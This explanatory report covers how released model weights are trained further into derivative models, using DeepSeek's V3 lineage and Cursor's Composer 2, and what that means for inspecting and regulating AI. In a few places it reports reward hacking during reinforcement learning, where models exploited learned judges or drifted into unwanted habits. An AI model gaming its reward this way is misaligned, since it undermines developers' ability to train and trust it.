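# Model weights as a base for continued training, distillation and derivative models

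## What model weights are and how they are trained further

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its architecture fixes which calculations happen and in what order. Its weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and together with the architecture they determine how the model responds to a question. Engineers design the architecture, while a training process sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little until the model predicts text well.

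Once training stops, the weights are an ordinary file. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download (these are "open-weight" models), and others guard them closely. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and can also train it further into a different and sometimes much more capable model. This complicates any attempt to regulate AI by inspecting models, because the developer may continue training a model after a regulator, treaty body or intelligence service has obtained a version of it.

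### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. For example, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, also called parameters, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The weights are stored in tables. One table has 129,280 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 7,168 columns, for a total of about 927 million weights. Most of the later layers hold about 11.5 billion weights each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), nearly all of them in 257 small sub-networks called "experts". At two bytes per weight, each of these layers takes up about 23 gigabytes and the whole model about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

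Only 37 billion of the model's parameters are active for any given token, because each token passes through one shared expert and eight of the 256 others, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The cost of training depends on this smaller number rather than the total.

The tables contain no list of the texts the model trained on and no sign that training is over. This follows from how a training step works. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, a formula turns the errors into a single number (the loss, L), and calculus gives the direction in which each weight w should move to make the loss smaller. The program then moves every weight a small step η that way:

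w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Each training step takes a set of weights and some data and produces a new set of weights of the same shape. The rule does not depend on where w_old came from, so the result of any step can be the starting point for another. Training programs also keep some running averages alongside the weights. These make a restart smoother, but a new run can rebuild them from scratch.

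A single training run therefore produces many possible starting points for further training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that LLM360, an open-source project, saved 360 numbered checkpoints, each over 100 gigabytes, while training a 65-billion-parameter model. The developer decides which checkpoint counts as "the model".

### Routes from one checkpoint to another

The first long stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Most developers publish little about what happens afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the entire training of the institute's family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including the data,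 code and intermediate checkpoints.

Continued pretraining needs only the weights and more text, and it can change every number in the file. The developers of Olmo 3 first trained the smaller model on 5.9 trillion tokens. Training it on another 100 billion tokens, rich in maths, code and worked reasoning, then raised its average score on a set of maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. That is a large gain for 1.7% more data, although the improvement was mostly in the areas the developers had targeted. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score rose from 62.3 to 66.9 in the same stage.

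The added training can also be as large as the original. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15 trillion tokens of text. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company built the successor by taking a checkpoint from near the end of that run and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

Further training can improve a model at one kind of task while making it worse at others. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 small models from scratch to separate the effects of each training stage. The more maths text their one-billion-parameter model was trained on after pretraining, the worse it did on general language tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in some of the original general text reduced this loss. After the same short round of fine-tuning, the model scored 6.0% on school maths problems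 without the extra maths text and 19.3% with 50 billion tokens of it. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised the score to 21.0%, but mixes with 1.6 billion or 16 billion general tokens both did worse than maths alone, so the best amount of general text is uncertain.

Training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The Olmo team used about 2.3 million examples to train its base models to write out their reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining, and it affects how the model uses its knowledge more than how much it knows. Too many passes over the same examples can also hurt. When Qi and colleagues repeated the same 100,000 maths examples, scores on similar problems rose until about the eighth pass, but scores on other kinds of reasoning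 peaked after two to four. A related method, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses problems and a reward instead of example answers. The reward can come from a program that checks the final number in a maths solution or runs tests on code. The model writes its own attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek and the Olmo team both use versions of GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem.

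In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights. Much supervised fine-tuning is distillation in this sense. The reasoning examples for Olmo 3 came largely from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. So Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, was trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, although none of its weights came from DeepSeek-R1. Weight ancestry is a narrower relation, in which one model's weights are the starting values for another's. Kimi K2.5 is related to its predecessors in both ways, since it started from Kimi K2's weights and later trained on answers generated by Kimi K2 and a reasoning version of it. The phrase "derivative model" can mean descent by weights or by outputs, and much of the argument over limits depends on which meaning is used.

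An adapter is a small file of extra weights added to a model without changing its original weights. Training one requires the same inputs as other training, such as examples or a reward, but much less memory. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of weights W, so that the model calculates with W + BA. One of DeepSeek-V3's expert tables, 7,168 by 2,048, has 14.7 million numbers. Thin tables of width 16 would need 16 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 147,456, or about 1% as many. The adapter is useless without the underlying model, but its owner can also permanently add BA to W, which leaves an ordinary set of weights and no separate adapter.

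Merging averages two or more sets of weights number by number, and it needs no data. The sets must have the same shape and usually come from closely related models. The Olmo team ran the 100-billion-token stage of its larger model twice, with the data in a different random order, and got maths scores of 66.8 and 65.4. The model made by merging the two checkpoints scored 69.7. The team saw no similar gain in its first trials with the smaller model and kept a single run for that one.

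### Lineage

A checkpoint's lineage is the chain of models and training steps that leads from it to its successors. A lineage can easily branch, as in *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows three lines of post-training from the same Olmo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight to RL, without training on example answers first.

When a model's weights are public, people other than its developer also make new models from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and counts 146 derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's release, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, meaning the same weights at lower numerical precision. The paper's full dataset covers 1.86 million models.

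Such trees depend on what uploaders choose to declare. According to *Model Cards*, its guide to documenting models, Hugging Face asks uploaders to name the base model in a text field, then classifies the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version. If an uploader leaves the field empty or fills it in wrongly, the tree will have a gap or an error.

### Counting the compute

The usual measure of how much training has gone into a model is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on it. A rule of thumb gives the figure for pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by something and adds the product to a sum, which makes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each weight should change costs about twice as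 much again, so four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, because the idle experts do no arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI does the same calculation and rounds the result to 3 × 10²⁴. The rule is approximate, partly because it leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. The result also depends on whether N includes the vocabulary tables. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, but the later "Chinchilla" work on scaling counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. For DeepSeek-V3, counting the tables or leaving them out changes the result by about 5%.

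Compute adds up as a model is trained further, and the later stages can be very small or about as large as the original pretraining. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million GPU hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, 119,000 to teach it to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, so post-training took under 0.2% of the total. For Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the added pretraining for Kimi K2.5 comes to roughly the same amount again. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to decide whether to count the added pretraining together with the original.

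### The verification problem

An inspector or intelligence service with a copy of a model can question it, test it on hard tasks and analyze its weights. Their findings are true of that copy, but the owner can keep training the original, and the copy will not change with it.

Olmo 3.1 is a clear public example of continued training. The Olmo team released the larger version of Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra steps took 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 12% of the GPU time of the main pretraining run. They consisted of further passes over the same problems, with no new data.

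| Test | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The gains are uneven, and chat quality fell. Still, even a perfectly careful test of the first release would have been badly out of date on instruction-following three weeks later. The team stopped because it ran short of compute, and Ettinger and colleagues note that performance had not yet levelled off.

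The inspector's first tests may also miss some of the copy's abilities, which better prompts, tools or more thinking time could bring out. Better testing can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot show what the owner has since done to the original.

People noticed early that a model's abilities at the end of pretraining were a poor guide to what it might do later. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on improvements made after pretraining and compared them by "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C does as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some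 improvements didn't change the weights, such as asking a model to reason step by step, which gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests. Others did, such as fine-tuning a model to use a calculator and a search engine, which gave a gain of more than 20 on some tests for about 0.1% of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, many of the figures are lower bounds from a single benchmark, and they had little confidence in any one of them. They suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one, to allow for later improvements.

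A buffer is one way to limit the model, meaning the checkpoint as it stands. It might bar the owner from publishing or running the file if it scores above a certain level. To check compliance, an inspector needs a copy of the checkpoint and a good set of tests. A limit on the lineage also covers whatever descends from the checkpoint. It might cap the total compute used along the chain, forbid further training, or require a new test of every successor. To check that, an inspector has to know what the owner's computers do after the owner hands over the copy. The drafters also have to define descent. If only inherited weights count, the rule doesn't cover a student model that learned everything from the original model's answers. If training on outputs counts too, Olmo 3 Think is a descendant of DeepSeek-R1, and a limit on that Chinese company's model would also apply to the Seattle non-profit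 that developed Olmo.

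## DeepSeek-V3-Base and the models trained from it

In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3 as a chat model, along with the base model it came from, V3-Base. Over the next twelve months the company made at least nine more models from V3-Base. The base model answers about 16% of the questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition for strong high-school students. A descendant from December 2025 scores 96% on the 2025 edition. DeepSeek documented most of the steps in between, so the family is an unusually good public record of how much developers can improve one set of weights in a year.

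### How R1-Zero learned from its own answers

DeepSeek made the first of these models, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to V3-Base, without first training it to imitate example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and gives most of its settings.

Each round starts with a question that has a checkable answer, such as a maths problem whose solution is a number. A short template instructs the model to write out its reasoning, then put the final answer in a marked place. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. It picks each token at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, so the answers differ, and some may be right and others wrong.

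A simple program scores the model's responses. A correct final answer to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A second reward, with the same weight, is for following the template. Nobody grades the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge, because in long training runs models tend to find answers that such a judge overrates, which is known as reward hacking.

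The program then compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same question. The result is the answer's advantage, A:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the template, so that the template reward is the same for all of them and cancels out. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are then:

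- correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so training programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

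This is why the starting model matters so much. A model that solves a problem with probability p fails all 16 attempts with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 1% for p = 25% but 85% for p = 1%. Epoch AI likewise thinks that RL works much better on a strong base model, because with a weak one rewards are too rare at the start.

The last step changes the weights. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. Training adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all answers, of

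min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

When A is positive, a higher ρ increases this quantity, so training makes the answer and all its reasoning more likely. When A is negative, training makes the answer less likely. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the benefit of continuing to raise a good answer's probability on the same batch. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the newest weights every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's movement away from V3-Base but didn't limit the total distance.

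Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. By the end, words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" were five to seven times as common as at the start.

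Some of the improvement could in principle come from memorized questions. V3-Base's training text runs to July 2024, and the AIME 2024 questions were public by then. DeepSeek deleted text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this misses paraphrases. Scores on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, are better evidence. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, and the chat version of V3 scored 43.2%.

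The source of the base model's first correct answers is less clear. Its training text included a great deal of maths and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add those answers on purpose. Its researchers also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, could not completely rule out such copying, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method could work without OpenAI's examples. Researchers also disagree about whether RL gave the model new abilities or brought out ones that V3-Base already had.

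### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at maths, but it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1, released on 20 January 2025, to fix these problems.

The team first collected thousands of correct R1-Zero answers. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, and V3 rewrote more. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1. RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2. The team then had Dev2 answer a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. Fine-tuning on this collection produced Dev3. A final 1,700 steps of RL produced R1. Reward models judged the answers to general questions only in the last 400 of these steps, because longer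 training against them led to reward hacking.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

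R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 at maths and better at the science questions. The later training stages mostly made the model easier to use.

DeepSeek made Dev3 by going back to V3-Base and fine-tuning it afresh. R1's weights therefore come from V3-Base by way of Dev3, and R1-Zero and Dev2 contributed only their answers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek also used an early, internal R1 model to generate reasoning examples for post-training the chat version of V3. It later trained the released R1 partly on text that V3 had generated. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, starting from other companies' weights.

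### What the reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price. R1-Zero and R1 together cost about 5.5% as much as the pretraining they depended on, and R1-Zero alone cost 3.8%.

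The $294,000 figure became public in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. It covers only the training added to V3-Base, so anyone without that model would have to pay for a base model first. It excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which ran on a different type of chip. The V3 figure also excludes earlier research and trial runs. Neither figure includes salaries, and both are based on a rental price for the hardware rather than what DeepSeek paid for it.

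Measured in arithmetic operations, the RL was smaller still. In early 2025, before DeepSeek had published its batch size, Epoch AI estimated that the main RL run had taken 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That estimate assumed 65,536 answers per step, and the true number was 512. Keeping Epoch AI's other assumptions, of 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run comes to

(5.3 × 10⁶) × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

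This is about 0.2% of V3's pretraining compute. The answers may well have been longer on average, but at four times the length the total would still be only around 1%. The share of GPU-hours is higher, probably because RL uses the chips less efficiently, for example when they sit idle until the longest answers finish. A regulator who counted FLOP would get a much smaller share for R1-Zero than one who counted GPU-hours, and neither would expect a fivefold rise in the AIME score from the share alone.

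### Two updates in the spring of 2025

DeepSeek released V3-0324, a new version of the chat model, on 24 March 2025. TechNode (2025) reported that it had 685 billion parameters, up from 671 billion, and that it came without a system card, the document in which developers describe a model's testing and risks. According to DeepSeek's notes, however, its structure is exactly the same as V3's, so the larger number probably reflects a different way of counting. The South China Morning Post, citing DeepSeek's data, reported that V3-0324 scored 59.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 39.6 for V3. Comparing the two architectures would not explain this 20-point improvement.

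DeepSeek released a new version of R1, R1-0528, on 28 May. It called the release a minor upgrade and attributed the gains to more compute and better algorithms in post-training. The model scored 87.5% on AIME 2025, up from 70% for the January version, and used about 23,000 tokens per question, up from 12,000, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google*. Part of the improvement therefore came with a higher running cost. The Decoder reported that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 60 to 68 on its general index, which it attributed mainly to additional RL. R1-0528 still used the December base model, according to Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*.

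### V3.1 and more pretraining

In August 2025 DeepSeek changed the base model itself. It had trained the original V3 to handle long texts in two phases of about 63 billion tokens each. For V3.1 it returned to the original base checkpoint and lengthened both phases: 630 billion tokens for texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and 209 billion for texts of up to 128,000, according to its model card. The total, which DeepSeek rounds to 840 billion in its release note, is 5.7% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the original pretraining.

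V3.1 can answer directly or reason at length first, so it replaced both the V3 and R1 lines. In reasoning mode it scored 88.4 on AIME 2025, hardly better than R1-0528. It improved mainly on tasks that take many steps with tools. V3.1 solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 45.4% for V3-0324 and 44.6% for R1-0528. DeepSeek attributes the gains in tool use to post-training, but it also changed the base model in the same release, so the published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

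### V3.2 and a change of architecture

V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, also changed the architecture. In a language model, attention normally relates each token to every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek added a small network, the "lightning indexer", which scores the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them for the main attention calculation. At the end of a 128,000-token text, this cuts the number of tokens in that calculation by a factor of more than 60. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each score takes little computation.

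*DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company added the new part to the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1. For the first 2.1 billion tokens, it froze all the old weights and trained only the indexer, so that the indexer's scores would match the pattern of the full attention. It then switched on token selection and trained all the weights on another 943.7 billion tokens. Together with the 839 billion tokens for V3.1, this brings the pretraining since V3-Base to almost 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% of the amount used for V3-Base itself.

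DeepSeek tested the effect of the new attention with an experimental release, V3.2-Exp, and matched its training to that of V3.1-Terminus. In DeepSeek's comparison, V3.2-Exp scored 89.3 on AIME 2025 and V3.1-Terminus scored 88.4. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The new attention made the model cheaper to run on long texts and left its abilities about the same.

Because engineers can add parts to a model between training steps, a rule that defined descendants by identical architecture would miss V3.2, even though nearly all of that model's weights started from V3-Base's. (The V4 family of 2026 has a different attention design again, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026).) Official documentation may not identify a model's ancestors either. In its technical documentation for V3.2, DeepSeek (2026) entered "N/A" under "Model dependencies", although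 the same document mentions continued training and compares the architecture with V3.1-Terminus.

### Specialists and larger-scale reinforcement learning

DeepSeek began post-training V3.2 by training separate specialist models from one base checkpoint. They covered six areas (maths, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, coding with tools, and web search), as well as writing and general questions. Each went through large-scale RL. DeepSeek then used all the specialists to generate training examples for the final model, so it did not need to merge their weights. Fine-tuning on these examples brought the final model to just below the specialists' level, and further RL closed the gap.

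DeepSeek also needed many more problems with checkable answers, so it used its own models to create 1,827 artificial environments, such as a travel database with tools for searching it, and 4,417 tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. One task is to plan a three-day trip that meets a long list of conditions on prices and ratings. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, since GRPO cannot learn from a task on which every attempt fails. RL on only these tasks improved the model's scores on three outside tests of tool use, while RL on coding and search did not.

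The team also changed GRPO so that the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean. In the example with 4 correct answers out of 16, this would give +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can choose different experts within the model for the same text, so DeepSeek now records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training. Liu and colleagues call this crucial for stable training, and the company has done it since V3-0324. The weights do not include this kind of know-how, which affects what a developer can make from a checkpoint.

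DeepSeek says post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, post-training took over 266,000 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 and 5,000 for the first V3. Liu and colleagues saw steady improvement as they used more compute for RL, and expected further increases to help.

They also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning problems and with a smaller penalty for long answers. It reached the gold-medal level in four contests from 2025:

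| Contest | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 | Repeated checking and revision of its own proofs |
| China Mathematical Olympiad | 102 of 126 | Repeated checking and revision of its own proofs |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | 492 of 600 (10th place) | 500 attempts per problem, 50 submitted |
| ICPC World Finals (university programming) | 10 of 12 problems (2nd place) | 32 attempts per problem, then filtering |

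The model had no tools or internet access, but its results also depended on how DeepSeek used it, and asking each question only once would have produced weaker results. For the programming olympiad, the rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, and DeepSeek chose the valid attempts with the longest reasoning. For the proofs, DeepSeek added data and a reward method from a separate project, DeepSeekMath-V2.

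### The family by date

No single test covers the whole family. The table gives the AIME scores that DeepSeek reported for single attempts, with V3.1 and later models in reasoning mode. The 2024 and 2025 exams have different questions, and the maximum answer length varied between releases, so small differences in score mean little.

| Date | Model | Main change | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
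| Dec 2024 | V3-Base | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.6 | – |
| Dec 2024 | V3 | Fine-tuning and RL on V3-Base | 39.2 | – |
| Jan 2025 | R1-Zero | RL alone on V3-Base | 77.9 | – |
| Jan 2025 | R1 | Fine-tuning and RL on V3-Base | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Mar 2025 | V3-0324 | New post-training | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | More compute in post-training | 91.4 | 87.5 |
| Aug 2025 | V3.1 | 839 billion more tokens, new post-training | 93.1 | 88.4 |
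| Sep 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Last update of V3.1 | – | 88.4 |
| Sep 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 946 billion more tokens, new attention | – | 89.3 |
| Dec 2025 | V3.2 | Specialists and more RL | – | 93.1 |
| Dec 2025 | V3.2-Speciale | RL on reasoning only, longer answers | – | 96.0 |

### What a holder of V3-Base could have known

In December 2024, ordinary tests of V3-Base alone would have given a fair idea of how much its successors would know. V3-Base scored 87.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and R1 scored 90.8. A year later, Liu and colleagues still named limited world knowledge as a weakness of V3.2 and attributed it to the smaller amount of compute used to train the model.

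The same tests would have been a poor guide to how well the model could reason after further training. Its 15.6% on AIME looks weak, but R1 scored 79.8% a month later. A better-informed inspector could have measured how often the model solved each problem in 16 or 100 attempts. Even occasional successes on hard problems give GRPO correct answers to reinforce, so this would have shown that RL was likely to help, though not how much.

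The most reliable test would have been to do the training. R1-Zero's main run cost about $200,000 in computer time, which a government could easily afford. But the inspector would also have needed tens of thousands of problems with checked answers and a team able to keep a long RL run stable. A failed attempt would have proved little about what DeepSeek could do.

The technical report released with the weights described GRPO and rule-based rewards, and it stated that an internal R1 model already existed and had helped train V3. A careful reader could have inferred from this, more easily than from the weights, that a reasoning model was coming.

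Nobody could have predicted the later models in detail from the checkpoint or the report. Their abilities depended on DeepSeek's later decisions to train on another 1.8 trillion tokens, replace the attention mechanism, and spend more on RL. They also depended on training material that did not exist in December 2024, including thousands of tasks that models trained from V3-Base would help write.

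## Composer 2, a coding model trained from another company's weights

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trained its software engineering model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained V3-Base itself before turning it into R1 and V3.2. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5, which starts from the same checkpoint, in May. Most of the information below about Composer 2 comes from the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026).

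Until then, Cursor had mostly run other companies' models. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor compares a model's weights to a storage drive that holds a certain number of bits. Cursor wanted to use that capacity only for coding, so that a model that was fairly cheap to run could compete with larger general models.

### Choosing the base

Cursor considered three open-weight models, all of them Chinese: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. It compared them on three tests of its own:

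- FreshBench asks factual questions about programming. Cursor wrote them from cases in which an earlier Composer model had to look something up.
- State tracking asks the model to write out a file as it stands after a long series of edits. The score is the average distance from the true file, in characters.
- Codebase loss measures how well the model predicts Cursor's own private code. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the program adds −log p to the total, so a lower total means better predictions.

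| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Codebase loss, millions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on two of the three. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5 because its performance was generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

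Cursor left out tests of how well each model worked as a coding agent because Chan and colleagues found them less predictive of the final result. RL can drastically change a model's abilities as an agent. They publish no figures to support this, but the team was about to spend a lot of money based on that judgement. An inspector trying to guess what a checkpoint could become might do well to leave out such tests too, and to test what the model knows and how well it predicts text in the field of concern.

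### Continued pretraining

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor trained all of them further in three phases. The first phase used most of the compute and trained the model on data that was mainly code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens. The second, shorter phase used sequences of 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long files and sessions. The last phase was brief supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Each doubling of the amount of training reduced the loss on Cursor's own code by roughly the same amount.

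Cursor also added new layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model faster to run. It started these layers from random values and trained them to reproduce the main model's predictions. DeepSeek similarly added a new part, the indexer, to an existing model for V3.2.

Cursor tested whether a lower loss during continued pretraining leads to a better agent after RL. It used a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters. The team trained three checkpoints with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same small dataset, and then gave each an identical RL run. Checkpoints with lower loss before RL had higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

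Three checkpoints of one model are limited evidence, and a fixed number of steps cannot show whether the weaker checkpoints would have caught up later. The result also compares only versions of the same model, so the loss may not rank different models correctly, and Cursor did not choose the candidate with the lowest loss. Still, an inspector can measure whether the owner's next checkpoint predicts code better than the last one. If it does, the same RL will probably produce a better coding agent.

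### Reinforcement learning in a copy of the product

A coding agent works in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout and can involve hundreds of steps.

Cursor trained Composer 2 on rollouts in a close copy of its product. Each task ran on its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. Each cluster could start more than 500 of these machines per second, and a separate program controlled their access to the internet. Cursor also ran a duplicate of its production servers so that tools such as code search would work as they do for customers.

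The RL method is related to GRPO. Cursor never used a problem twice, unlike the Olmo team, which went through the same set repeatedly. As DeepSeek did for V3.2, Cursor stopped dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task are correct, but eight earn 1.01 and eight earn 1.00 because of a small bonus for style. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation 0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation turns advantages of +0.005 and −0.005 into +1 and −1, as if the difference in style were as important as the difference between working and broken code.

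Correct code was not the only goal. Cursor gave extra rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, the team had to step in with further rewards. It also charged the model for effort, x, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

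The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for illustration, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. The penalty therefore gives the model a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly and little incentive to give up on long ones.

When a task is too long for its context window, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed later. During RL training, the average score and the best score from several attempts both rose, which is relevant to the debate over whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

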